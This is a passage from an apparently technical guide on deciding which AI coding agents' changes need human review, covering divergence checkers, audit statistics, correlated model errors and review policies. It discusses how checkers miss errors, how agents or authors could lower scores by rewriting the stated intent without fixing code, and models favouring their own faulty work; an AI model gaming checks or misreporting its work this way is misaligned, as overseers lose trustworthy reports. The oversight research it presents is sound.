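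The notice should also be brief. In Newman and colleagues' survey, 53% said that AI review comments were too long or complex at least half the time. One interviewee found it intolerable to scroll through 15 comments at once, so they had a tool show them one at a time. If the payment change had a dozen findings, the notice could show the two most serious and link to the rest.

A reviewer who receives a good notice may check only the lines it lists. In the survey, 46% of developers worried at least half the time that their own review was insufficient after they had relied on AI. Newman and colleagues list over-reliance among the four most severe problems with using AI for review, and it is the only one of the four for which developers offered no helpful strategy. The line about double billing partly addresses over-reliance by reminding the reviewer that the checker compared the change only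 with the request. For code that handles money, the team could also ask the reviewer to read the change and write down any concerns before opening the notice. This would take longer, and whether it catches more problems is untested.

The notice ends with questions, such as "Does 'three attempts' include the first?", because a reviewer has to think about the request to answer them, whereas an "approve" button is too easy to press. The answers belong in the record of intent, where the checker can use them on the corrected version. The different rejection rates for plans and permission prompts give some indirect support for this approach. A team could test it by giving half its reviewers the questions and the other half a plain approve button, then comparing how many real mismatches each group misses.

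## Finding out what the rule misses

A log of flagged changes shows a checker's precision but not its miss rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 changes, rule A's log lists 114 flags, 16 of them correct. The log has no entry for the 4 divergent changes among the other 886, and it would look the same if there were 400.

Reverts and defect reports cover unflagged changes, but only when somebody notices a problem and traces it to the right change. The deleted test in the payment example might never lead to a report, because the harm comes when a later change breaks what the test used to check, and developers blame that later change. Developers also revert changes that did exactly what the author asked for but proved to be a bad idea. Adams and colleagues judge Meta's RADAR by reverts and incidents, which suits a system built to avoid incidents, but a team would learn little about divergence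 from these measures.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) suggests how long an unreported mistake can last. Ten coding agents worked through 280 series of 20 requests, building on their own earlier code. Hidden tests checked the code after each request, but the agents never saw the results. They later fixed the code behind only 14–33% of the failed tests, and requests that built on broken code failed about twice as often as others. People would presumably notice more than these agents did, but it is risky to assume that someone will soon notice a missed divergence.

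### Running the rule silently first

Before putting the rule into effect, the team can run it silently. The checker scores every change, but reviewers don't see the scores and review every change as usual, so flagged and unflagged changes get the same scrutiny. Once the rule is live, unflagged changes get less scrutiny, so people find fewer of the problems in them and the rule seems to miss fewer problems than it does.

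Operators of other automated controls already work this way. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a company gateway for AI services where new controls run on real traffic, without blocking anything, until the operators understand their effect. *VeriWeave Govern* (2026) recommends that reviewers use the silent stage to inspect cases where the control's decisions differ from existing practice. The team then enforces the control for well-understood kinds of action first and extends it to others later.

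A silent trial is very good at exposing false alarms. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) reports one for a checker that monitors an AI agent in daily use. On its first run, the checker wrongly flagged star ratings that about ten sources repeated for good reason, and it would have made the same error every day. The developers fixed it that day, and the checker then flagged nothing for 26 days. Either nothing went wrong in that time or the checker missed whatever did, and someone has to review unflagged output to find out which.

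### Labelling a random sample

The next step is to draw a random sample of unflagged changes and have two people label each one. They should see the code and the author's side of the conversation, but not the checker's score, the agent's closing description or each other's labels.

Suppose the team samples 300 of rule A's 886 unflagged changes, of which 4 diverge. The sample leaves out 586 changes, and it finds nothing if all 4 are among them:

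chance of finding none = (586/886) × (585/885) × (584/884) × (583/883) ≈ 19%

At 20 minutes per change, each labeller would spend 100 hours on an audit that has about a one in five chance of finding none of the 4. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the team would have to sample about 466 changes, more than half of the total.

An empty audit still sets a limit on how many misses there can be. If a share p of the unflagged changes diverge, a sample of n finds none with a probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the "rule of three":

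highest plausible share ≈ 3/n

For a sample of 300, the limit is 1%, or about 9 of 886 changes. Rule A correctly flagged 16 divergent changes, so it could be missing 9 of 25, or 36%. (The exact limit is 7 changes and a miss rate of 30%, because the sample covers a third of the total and the rule of three assumes a much smaller share.) If the labellers notice only half of the problems, the limit doubles to 2%, or about 18 changes, and the miss rate could exceed 50%.

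A team can spread the labelling over time, for instance by doing 25 changes a week for 12 weeks. It can also sample more heavily where misses are likely. In the calibration table shown earlier, 930 changes scored below a cut-off of 26, and 5 of them diverged. A random sample of 150 would contain 0.8 divergent changes on average, whereas reviewing all 150 changes that scored 11–25 would find 3. The lowest band still needs its own sample, because the checker may be completely wrong about a change and score it close to zero. If the team labels 78 of the 780 changes in that band, each divergent change it finds represents about ten in the whole band.

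### When the labellers disagree

When divergence is rare, two people can agree on almost every change and still disagree about the ones that matter. Suppose each labeller marks 3 of the 300 changes as divergent, but only one change is on both lists. They agree on 296 changes, or 98.67%. Two people who each marked 1% at random would agree on 98.02%, so

kappa = (0.9867 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802) ≈ 0.33

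The labellers should then discuss the four disputed changes. If they conclude that all four diverge, each labeller missed two that the other found, and there are probably others that neither found. A standard estimate of the total multiplies the two labellers' counts and divides by the number of changes both found, which gives 3 × 3 / 1 = 9 divergent changes in the sample, compared with the 5 they found. The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. It also assumes that the labellers miss changes independently. If both tend to miss the same subtle problems, the true total is probably higher.

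Other disputes are about what the author meant. If the payment client sends four requests, one labeller may call that a match and the other a divergence, depending on whether they count the first request as one of the "three attempts". The labellers can't settle this by discussion, so they have to ask the author. If the author doesn't know either, the change is neither a miss nor a correct pass, and the record of intent is at fault.

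Such cases are common even in simple code. Farrag examined 135 short programs that benchmarks had labelled correct but at least one model had rejected. After checking them against their written requirements, Farrag still classed 29 as ambiguous.

The labellers therefore need a third option. *AIRA* (2026), a framework for inspecting AI-generated code, has reviewers mark each check as pass, fail or unknown, and warns that unknown "does not mean safe". A team can calculate its results twice, counting the unknowns first as matches and then as divergences. Suppose 2 of the 300 changes diverge and 8 remain unknown. Between about 6 and 30 of the 886 unflagged changes would then be divergent, and rule A's miss rate would be between 27% and 65%. With a range that wide, the team would learn more from clearer requests than from a larger sample.

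Using a model for both labels would be cheaper, but its agreement with itself is weak evidence that the labels are correct. In *Accepted but Wrong* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna twice audited the written criteria for judging a set of code repairs. The two audits agreed on 91% of items (kappa 0.73). Three people then reviewed 40 of the criteria and upheld none of the model's 11 objections that a criterion was too strict. One of the three had helped write the criteria and knew the study's results, so the review wasn't fully independent, but the other two also upheld none of the objections.

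### Planting known divergences

A random audit finds too few misses to show which kinds of divergence the checker overlooks. To find out, the team can plant changes that diverge from the author's intent in known ways and count how many of each kind the checker flags. The team should keep the planted changes out of the codebase and the ordinary statistics, and avoid tuning the checker on them.

One way to test the rule is to leave the retry limit out of the request given to the agent, but include it in the one given to the checker. The agent will then write code, tests and a description that all fit the incomplete request, as it might after misreading the full one. This is more realistic than the obvious method of deleting the limit from a good change. Mahmud found that models missed real bugs about three times as often as planted ones.

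Cuadron and Gupta's results suggest how much realism matters. They had ten models review 1,090 wrong implementations that agents had submitted as finished, each paired with a correct one by the same agent. The models could write and run tests. Seven accepted 77–95% of the wrong implementations. The other three accepted 40–55% but also rejected 41–58% of the correct ones. The best model judged both implementations in a pair correctly only 19% of the time.

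By contrast, the models in Farrag's study missed about 1% of faulty programs. Those were short functions, mostly with planted bugs, whereas Cuadron and Gupta used mistakes that agents had made in whole projects and failed to notice. Their test is closer to the cases an escalation rule has to handle. It may be somewhat too hard, because a model wrote the specifications from the hidden tests and could have described some requirements poorly. Still, a checker that catches 29 of 30 planted faults could do much worse on an agent's own mistakes. Whenever the random audit finds a real miss, the team should add it to the test set.

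### Breaking down the results

A single miss rate can hide a serious weakness, so the team should report its results by agent, task type and size of change. In the pull-request study, flag rates ranged from 0.4% to 8.7% across agents. The task can matter as much as the agent. In Cuadron and Gupta's test, all ten agents failed the same 16% of the series on the first attempt, and all ten completed another 16%. If the agents had failed independently, fewer than one series would have fallen into either group.

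However, each group is small. If 25 of the 300 sampled changes are large features by one agent and none diverges, the true share of divergent changes in that group could still be as high as 12%, by the rule of three. Choosing a few broad groups in advance and combining several months of results is better than searching dozens of small groups for the worst one, which may look worst only by chance.

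### When the agent and the checker misread the request alike

A checker catches most of an agent's misreadings if its own mistakes are unrelated to the agent's. For example, if each misreads 5% of requests, both misread the same request 2.5 times in 1,000. But if the checker misreads half of the requests that the agent misread, this happens 25 times in 1,000, and the checker may give all 25 changes a good score.

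Tests don't necessarily help. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) points out that an agent that misunderstands a specification can write code and tests that agree with each other but are both wrong. A separate agent may make the same mistake if it reads the first agent's code or explanation. According to *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a reviewer without an outside specification checks the code "against itself, not against intent".

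*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) measured how often separately written programs fail together. Five agent systems running various models wrote 48 working versions of one program, in three languages, from the same specification. On a million random inputs, two or more versions failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many versions made the same geometrical mistake, drawing a circle through three points where the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. An ambiguous passage about angles in the specification caused some other failures.

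Using different agent systems didn't remove the problem. Of the 158 pairs of versions that came from different systems and both had failures, 87 failed on exactly the same inputs. Majority votes among three versions cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but mostly by outvoting a single very bad version. The worst groups of three still failed 419 times because their members shared a mistake. The experiment repeated one from 1986, in which programs written separately by 27 programmers also failed together far more often than chance would predict. Two human labellers can therefore share a misreading too.

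Studies outside programming have found the same pattern:

- Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common.
- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%.
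- *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.391 between the errors of nine models. The panel was therefore worth only 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent votes.

Wrong answers can easily match on a multiple-choice question, so these rates won't carry over directly to code. Shared mistakes in code can also be harder to see. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) describes a problem on which 34 faulty programs failed in 16 different ways, mostly because of the same underlying error.

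Using a different model as the checker is still sensible. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared review setups on 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the model that wrote the material found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by that model and one by a different model together found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by the strongest outside model, so that outside model's ability may explain the gain. Song also couldn't verify some of the records.

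### Whether models favour their own work

A model might also be lenient towards its own code. In Cuadron and Gupta's review experiment, the reviewers were not told who had written each implementation, but the three GPT models accepted 68–82% of their own wrong implementations, compared with 37–52% of other models'. Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 91% of its own and 75% of the others'. Two more models showed smaller differences, and four showed no clear difference.

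This may not be favouritism, since a model that misreads a request while coding may misread it again while reviewing. Style is another possible explanation. *Style, Not Self* (2026) found that Claude Haiku preferred its own solution to DeepSeek's 75% of the time, but two other models also preferred Haiku's solution, 63–64% of the time. Haiku's preference for documented code, whoever wrote it, explained much of the remaining difference. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) recommends comparing a model's scores with a trusted judgement of quality, because the model's own work may be better. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) found that models were no more likely to reject a valid correction to their own draft than to someone else's, though the study used written text rather than code and could have missed a difference of up to 13 points.

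There is better evidence that the conversation in which a model reviews code affects its judgment. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, asked models to rate code patches either in a fresh conversation or right after writing them. In a fresh conversation, the models rated a patch that passed its tests above one that failed them in 99% of comparisons. This fell to 89–92% in the conversation where the model had written the patch, mainly because the model overrated its bad patches. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect by itself. The bias was weaker or absent when the code came from elsewhere, so testing a self-checking agent on code it didn't write can make it look more reliable than it is.

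So the checker should run in a fresh conversation, preferably with a different model from the agent's. The team can use the audit to test whether that is enough, by comparing miss rates for changes where the agent and checker used the same model and changes where they used different models.

### Improving the score without improving the code

If a high score delays a change, its author has a reason to lower the score, and so does an agent told to clear the flag. Either could correct the code, but rewriting the intent or the description may be quicker. For the payment client, someone could edit the summary to say "retries until the charge succeeds". A checker that infers the intent partly from the summary might then find nothing missing.

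So far this is an expectation. Maddila and colleagues' comparison of authors suggests that people respond to the drift score. It can't show whether any of them gamed it, because it left out pairs of versions whose inferred intent had changed much, which is where a rewritten intent would show up. Cuadron and Gupta observed a different side effect of feedback. When agents were told only that their work had failed and got one chance to repair it, they completed more series, but the share of series in which they broke a previously passing test rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

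A team can look for gaming by keeping a copy of the original request that can't be edited, and counting the flags that disappear without a code change. Some will disappear for legitimate reasons, such as the author deciding to allow five attempts. The author should confirm each revision to the request, and the labellers should check a sample against the original wording. If scores keep falling while the labellers find as much divergence as before, people or agents are probably lowering the scores without improving the changes.

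### When to recalibrate

An audit's results apply only to the combination of agent, checker and kind of work that it tested. Kim and colleagues advise measuring error rates separately for each pairing of a model and its judge. Changing either model therefore calls for a new audit, even if the new model is better. At the rates in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment, replacing Claude Opus 5 with GPT-6 Astra as the checker would raise false alarms among 980 matching changes from about 27 to about 570.

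A new checker can run silently beside the old one. To find out which makes fewer errors, people need to label only the changes on which the two disagree, because on the rest both checkers are right or both are wrong. The team still needs to label a random sample of the rest to estimate how many problems both miss.

New kinds of task need the same treatment, for instance when a team that has used agents for bug fixes starts using them for whole features. Changes in how people write requests are easier to overlook. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, scope statements greatly reduced both misses and false alarms without any change to the checkers. Both could rise if developers start pasting in tickets instead of writing their own requests.

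### Signs that a rule is failing

VeriWeave Govern suggests tracking the share of unnecessary reviews, the time changes spend waiting, the reviewers' workload and the reasons for escalation that keep recurring. Together with the audits, these figures give a team several warning signs:

- Reviewers dismiss a growing share of flags, or approve flagged changes faster than they could have read them.
- The number of flags drops suddenly after a model update, while audits find as much divergence as before.
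- Labellers find divergent changes among those with the lowest scores.
- Flags disappear after edits to the request or description, with no change to the code.
- The share of changes labelled "unknown" is rising.
- Reverts or incidents cluster in one agent's work or one type of task, and the checker rarely flags it.
- Nobody has labelled any unflagged changes since the last new model.

The team should decide in advance which of these would send a whole class of changes back to ordinary review. Meta can pause RADAR for any automated use that causes an incident, but a team using a divergence rule shouldn't wait for an incident, since many of the changes the rule misses will never cause one that anyone traces back to them.

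## Combining the rule with other grounds for human review

Even an escalation rule that caught every divergence would let some harmful changes through, because an author can ask for something harmful without realising it. Suppose the payment client's author asks the agent to log every failed charge in full so that failures are easier to investigate. The agent does so, and customers' card numbers end up in a file that many employees can read. A good divergence checker would pass this change. It could also pass retry code that sometimes bills a customer twice, since the author never mentioned double billing.

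A low divergence score is evidence that the author got what they asked for, but not that the change is safe. A team also needs grounds for human review that don't depend on the request.

### What other checks can catch

The simplest ground for review is the location of the change. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, singles out build scripts and deployment settings because they run automatically, often with elevated privileges. It gives similar attention to files of standing instructions for coding agents, such as CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, because one edit there can affect every later session. Even if such an edit does exactly what the author wanted, someone who knows the deployment system should still look at it.

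Irreversible effects justify a review even when the request is clear. If an author asks an agent to delete last year's orders, the deletion matches the request, but the author may have forgotten that the accountants need them. Checks before execution can stop such an action if the team has defined the action well. Claude Code's auto mode treats any server with "prod" or "production" in its name as sensitive by default, so it could miss a live server called "atlas" until the team lists it. A firm checkpoint also has to inspect the whole command. Anthropic warns that a rule requiring approval for commands that begin with "git push" won't match a push that begins with "git -C".

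Size alone is not a reliable sign that a change is dangerous. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (Kurup and Silyutin, 2026) describes a model built to identify risky changes at Amazon's Prime Video. The model found 83% of them on average across two datasets, with an F1 of 0.81. The numbers of lines added and deleted were noisy predictors, and the structural complexity of the code was a much stronger one. A size limit is still useful because people review very large changes badly. The remedy is usually to split the change, since a second reviewer given all of it would also tire and wouldn't help much.

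Security scans can find dangers in the way an agent fulfils a request. OWASP warns that AI tools often suggest software packages that don't exist, and that attackers register malicious packages under those names. An author who asks for "a library that reads spreadsheets" could get one that also steals passwords. A scan can check how old a package is and whether it has known vulnerabilities, neither of which the author would mention in the request.

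An existing test can reveal that a change has broken a feature the author wasn't thinking about. This works only if the agent can't remove the test unnoticed, so OWASP recommends automatic flags for deleted tests and for changes that reduce the number of conditions the tests check.

Some changes pass all their tests and still cause outages. *A Preliminary Study on Explaining Risk of Code Changes* (2026), from an unnamed large company, attributes severe incidents to subtle interactions, incomplete validation and misconfigured settings. These problems can occur even when the request was understood correctly. A model trained on past incidents can estimate the risk that a change will cause another.

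Random selection is the only ground on this list that doesn't require someone to have foreseen the problem. It catches few bad changes, but a team that never reads changes that appear safe won't discover that it needs a new check.

### Meta's code spotlight

ARCTIC's code spotlight component picks out the parts of a change that most need a person's attention. A model first reads the change, its title and summary, and the modified files, and proposes places to look. In a second pass, it keeps only the findings that meet five criteria, including that the claim is correct and that a senior engineer would accept the comment. The reviewer sees the few most severe findings.

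Maddila and colleagues compared spotlight with Meta's existing AI reviewer on 298 changes. Human reviewers had found at least one real problem in 208 of them. The other 90 were final versions of changes whose authors had fixed earlier problems.

| | Existing AI reviewer | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|
| Quality estimation, 208 problematic changes | 0.239 | 0.582 |
| Quality estimation, all 298 changes | 0.454 | 0.594 |
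| Problematic changes where a top-five finding was in the right place | 3.0% | 9.8% |
| Precision on problematic changes | 3.6% | 10.8% |
| Recall on problematic changes | 3.3% | 9.7% |
| Seconds to first result | 335.9 | 55.4 |

Quality estimation measures whether the system was right to comment on a change or stay silent. Spotlight scores 2.4 times as high as the existing reviewer on problematic changes, but lower on clean ones (second row). If the score is the share of changes judged correctly, spotlight commented on about 58% of the problematic changes and 38% of the clean ones, while the existing reviewer commented on 24% and 5%. The gap between problematic and clean changes is about 20 points for both systems, so much of spotlight's gain seems to come from commenting more often. Maddila and colleagues say that both systems handle clean changes well, but these figures support that only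 for the existing reviewer.

Escalating every change with a spotlight finding would send more than a third of the clean changes to a reviewer. A lack of findings is also only weak evidence that a change is clean, since spotlight found nothing in about 42% of the problematic changes. This matters because ARCTIC lets authors review their own changes when drift is low and spotlight finds nothing.

The low precision and recall may make the findings look worse than they are, because Maddila and colleagues counted a finding as correct only if it matched a problem that a human reviewer had raised, and human reviewers miss problems. Spotlight is also faster and uses about a fifth as many tokens. It seems useful for suggesting where to start reading, but when it finds nothing, a team should still review any change that qualifies for human review on other grounds.

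The same caution applies to counting a general AI review as a security check. Only 2.0% of 2,000 comments by Meta's existing AI reviewer concerned security, compared with 19.1% of human comments. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the human comments came from a selected set that had led to code improvements, while the AI comments included ones that developers ignored. Among AI comments that developers acted on, 20.1% concerned security. So the AI reviewer can make useful security comments, but they are a very small share of its comments overall.

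### A risk score in daily use

Meta's RADAR, which merges some low-risk changes without waiting for a human reviewer, is the best-documented example of selecting changes by predicted risk. Its risk score began as an alternative to code freezes, periods such as the holiday season when a company blocks nearly all changes to avoid outages. Under the original rule, described in *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (2024), a developer whose change scored above the threshold during a freeze could modify it to lower the score, wait until the freeze ended, or ask managers for an exception on one of several standard grounds.

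Adams and colleagues give an example in which the score flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause an incident in the live product. At those rates, a flagged change is (0.6/0.1) / (0.4/0.9) = 13.5 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one. That is a strong signal, but it would still miss 40% of the changes that cause incidents.

RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The median time changes spent waiting for and undergoing review was 35% lower than for human-reviewed changes. We can't tell from its low revert and incident rates, given earlier, how the same changes would have fared with human reviewers. A footnote seems to say that experts examined the incidents and judged that human review would have caught none of them, but its wording is ambiguous and it gives no count.

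Risk scores and divergence scores miss different problems. If an author asks for extra logging in the payment client and the agent adds it to the refund software, the change is probably harmless and could get a very low risk score. But it is still the wrong change, and the author won't have the extra logs when a payment fails.

### A combined decision table

Any one ground in the table below is enough to require its response. Averaging the grounds into a single score would be a mistake, because a perfect match with the request could then cancel out a dangerous edit to a deployment script. The last two columns apply each ground to the original payment change and to a one-line fix to a misspelt word in the manual.

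| Ground | Response | Payment client | Documentation fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence above the team's threshold | Author clarifies the intent and the agent corrects the change | Yes: no limit, deleted test | No |
| Sensitive code or file | Its owner reviews the whole change | Yes: charges cards | No |
| Effect that nobody can undo | A person approves it before it happens | Yes, once it charges real cards | No |
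| Too large or complex to review well | Author splits it | No | No |
| Security finding | Someone with security knowledge reviews it | Only if a scan finds something | No |
| Failed, deleted or weakened test | Change waits until someone resolves it | Yes: deleted test | No |
| High predicted risk of an outage | Owner reviews it and the team releases it gradually | Probably | No |
| Random selection | Someone without the scores reviews it | If drawn | If drawn |
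| None of these | Author confirms it and it merges | Doesn't apply | Applies unless drawn |

Suppose the agent now adds the retry limit and restores the test. The change then matches the request and passes every test, but an engineer responsible for payments still has to review it because the code charges cards. That review is the best chance of catching the double billing. The documentation fix needs only a glance from its author. But if the same one-line edit were in AGENTS.md, it would count as a change to a sensitive file, even if it looked like documentation.

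Adding grounds also adds review work. If each of seven grounds flagged 5% of changes independently, together they would flag 1 − 0.95⁷ ≈ 30%. The real share would be lower because the grounds overlap, as they do for the payment client. For each ground, a team can record the changes that no other ground flagged and how many of them had real problems. If changes flagged only for size never have real problems, the team can raise the size limit. It should be slower to relax a ground meant for rare disasters, since such a ground can normally go a year without catching one.

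### What projects and companies require

Several large open-source projects make the person who submits a change answer for all of it. When the compiler project LLVM introduced such a policy, it cited an increase in "LLM-assisted nuisance contributions" during 2025. Under its *AI Tool Use Policy*, contributors may use any tool, but they must read everything it produced before asking anyone else to review it, and they must be able to answer questions about it. The policy bans agents that act in the project's online spaces without human approval. It also strongly recommends that contributors write their own pull request descriptions, which would give a divergence checker a better record of intent.

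The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance makes the human submitter responsible for reviewing all AI-generated code. An agent may not add the "Signed-off-by" line that certifies the right to submit the code, because only a person can legally certify this. For bug fixes, the guidance tells AI assistants to report what they couldn't build or test and never to send anything themselves.

The kernel's experience suggests that a rule shouldn't depend on knowing which code came from an AI system. For several months, the project asked contributors to name their AI tools in an "Assisted-by" line. In July 2026 the developer Jeff Layton proposed dropping this because not everyone complied and nobody was sure what the information was for. Pinchart (2026) pointed out on the project's mailing list that the project still asked contributors, in another document, to disclose such tools. The current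 guidance for AI assistants has no section on the "Assisted-by" line. Most of the grounds in the decision table can be applied equally well without a label, since a bad edit to a deployment script is dangerous whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that senior engineers in Amazon's retail business would have to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*). Amazon says reports of new approval requirements are false. It also says that only one of the recent retail incidents involved an AI tool, and that in that case an engineer followed bad advice the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

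Amazon's cloud business tightened its rules after a separate incident in December 2025. GeekWire relays a report that engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, work on a system that was then interrupted for 13 hours. Amazon blamed an engineer's overly broad permissions rather than the agent, but The Stack reports that the company introduced mandatory peer review for access to live systems. Such access is a sensible ground for review whichever account of the cause is right, because it concerns what a mistake could damage.

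OWASP goes further than a rule about sensitive systems. It advises teams to give every AI-generated change a human owner and to require a developer's explicit approval before merging, with no AI review accepted as a substitute. It also advises reviewers to look at every changed file, because those who concentrate on the requested change tend to miss edits outside its scope. OWASP calls this the most common failure in reviewing agents' work, though it offers no figures. A divergence checker that lists unrequested changes addresses this problem, but under OWASP's guidance it could not replace the human reviewer.

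### Whether a person should review every change

Reviewing every change has benefits that a count of caught bugs doesn't include. Authors take more care when they know a colleague will read their work, and reviewers learn how the code is changing. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that automation can reduce this learning. They consider the trade-off favourable at present because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but say this may shift as it handles more. Universal review also protects against failures that nobody has built a check for, and makes clear who approved each change.

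The trouble is that a requirement to review everything doesn't create the time to do it. Suppose a team has 1,000 changes and 100 hours for review. It can spend 6 minutes on each change or 20 minutes on each of 300. If reviewers notice 20% of serious problems in 6 minutes and 60% in 20, selective review catches more whenever

share of problems in the selected changes > 20% / 60% ≈ 33%

A random selection of 300 changes would contain 30% of the problems on average, so the selection needs to be only slightly better than chance. But these detection rates are invented, and the answer depends heavily on them. If reviewers noticed 50% of the problems in 6-minute reviews, the selected changes would have to contain more than 83% of them. A team should therefore find out how many problems it catches in quick reviews before giving them up.

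The right answer also depends on what happens after a merge. Meta releases changes in stages, watches for trouble and can reverse them quickly. Adams and colleagues caution that their results may not apply where tests are less reliable or releases less gradual. LLVM's maintainers often receive code from people they don't know, and if they merge a change they should have rejected, they may have to maintain it for years. LLVM's policy is meant mainly to protect reviewers' time, on the principle that a contribution should be worth at least the effort of reviewing it. It therefore requires contributors to read the code first, which filters out some bad changes before they reach a maintainer.

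Both approaches allow exceptions for narrow, predictable work. At Meta, an engineer can approve a fixed, mechanical transformation once, and the resulting changes then merge without individual AI review. LLVM allows one bot to maintain a particular set of build files. In both cases, people have judged the process in advance, which is easier to justify than trusting an agent with whatever task comes next.

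For most teams, it seems best to have the author read every AI-written change and to use the decision table to choose who else should read it. The evidence on inattentive approval suggests that an author's reading is an imperfect check, but it keeps someone answerable and takes less effort than adding a second reviewer. The team can exempt a narrow kind of change, such as formatting, once random audits have shown that problems in it are rare and minor, but should keep auditing it afterwards.

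### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, but it doesn't require anyone to review every AI-written change. Article 14, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it safely and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it too much.

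How much oversight a system needs depends on its risks, its autonomy and the context. The Act sets a number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This requirement has exceptions, for instance in some police and border work.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It can be a product, or a safety component of one, covered by certain EU safety laws, such as those on medical devices or machinery. Or its purpose can fall within a sensitive area listed in the Act's Annex III. According to The National Law Review, these areas include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure.

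Neither group has to comply yet. An amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for products under the safety laws, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Most software development tools will fall outside Article 14 even then, because classification depends heavily on a system's intended purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk AI (2026) emphasize this, and writing software isn't one of the uses in Annex III. Under the amendment, a safety component must also be intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Systems meant only for purposes such as user assistance, automation or convenience are excluded, and that describes an ordinary coding agent fairly well. If an agent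 helps to build an AI system that assesses loan applicants, the oversight duty will normally apply to the loan system, not the agent.

A team's own checker could still fall under the law if the team uses it to judge people. DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a tool may be high-risk if it materially influences employment decisions, even when a person makes the final decision. A code-review tool might therefore become high-risk if a manager used developers' drift scores to decide on promotions. The guidelines are only a draft, and Addleshaw Goddard notes that they won't bind the courts, but keeping the scores out of performance reviews would avoid the legal question and give developers less reason to game the scores.

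Other laws may affect which changes a team can exempt from human review. RADAR, for example, never automatically approves code covered by the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, a US law on financial reporting. The payment client's owners should find out which financial rules and contracts apply to their code before they let any change merge without a second reviewer.
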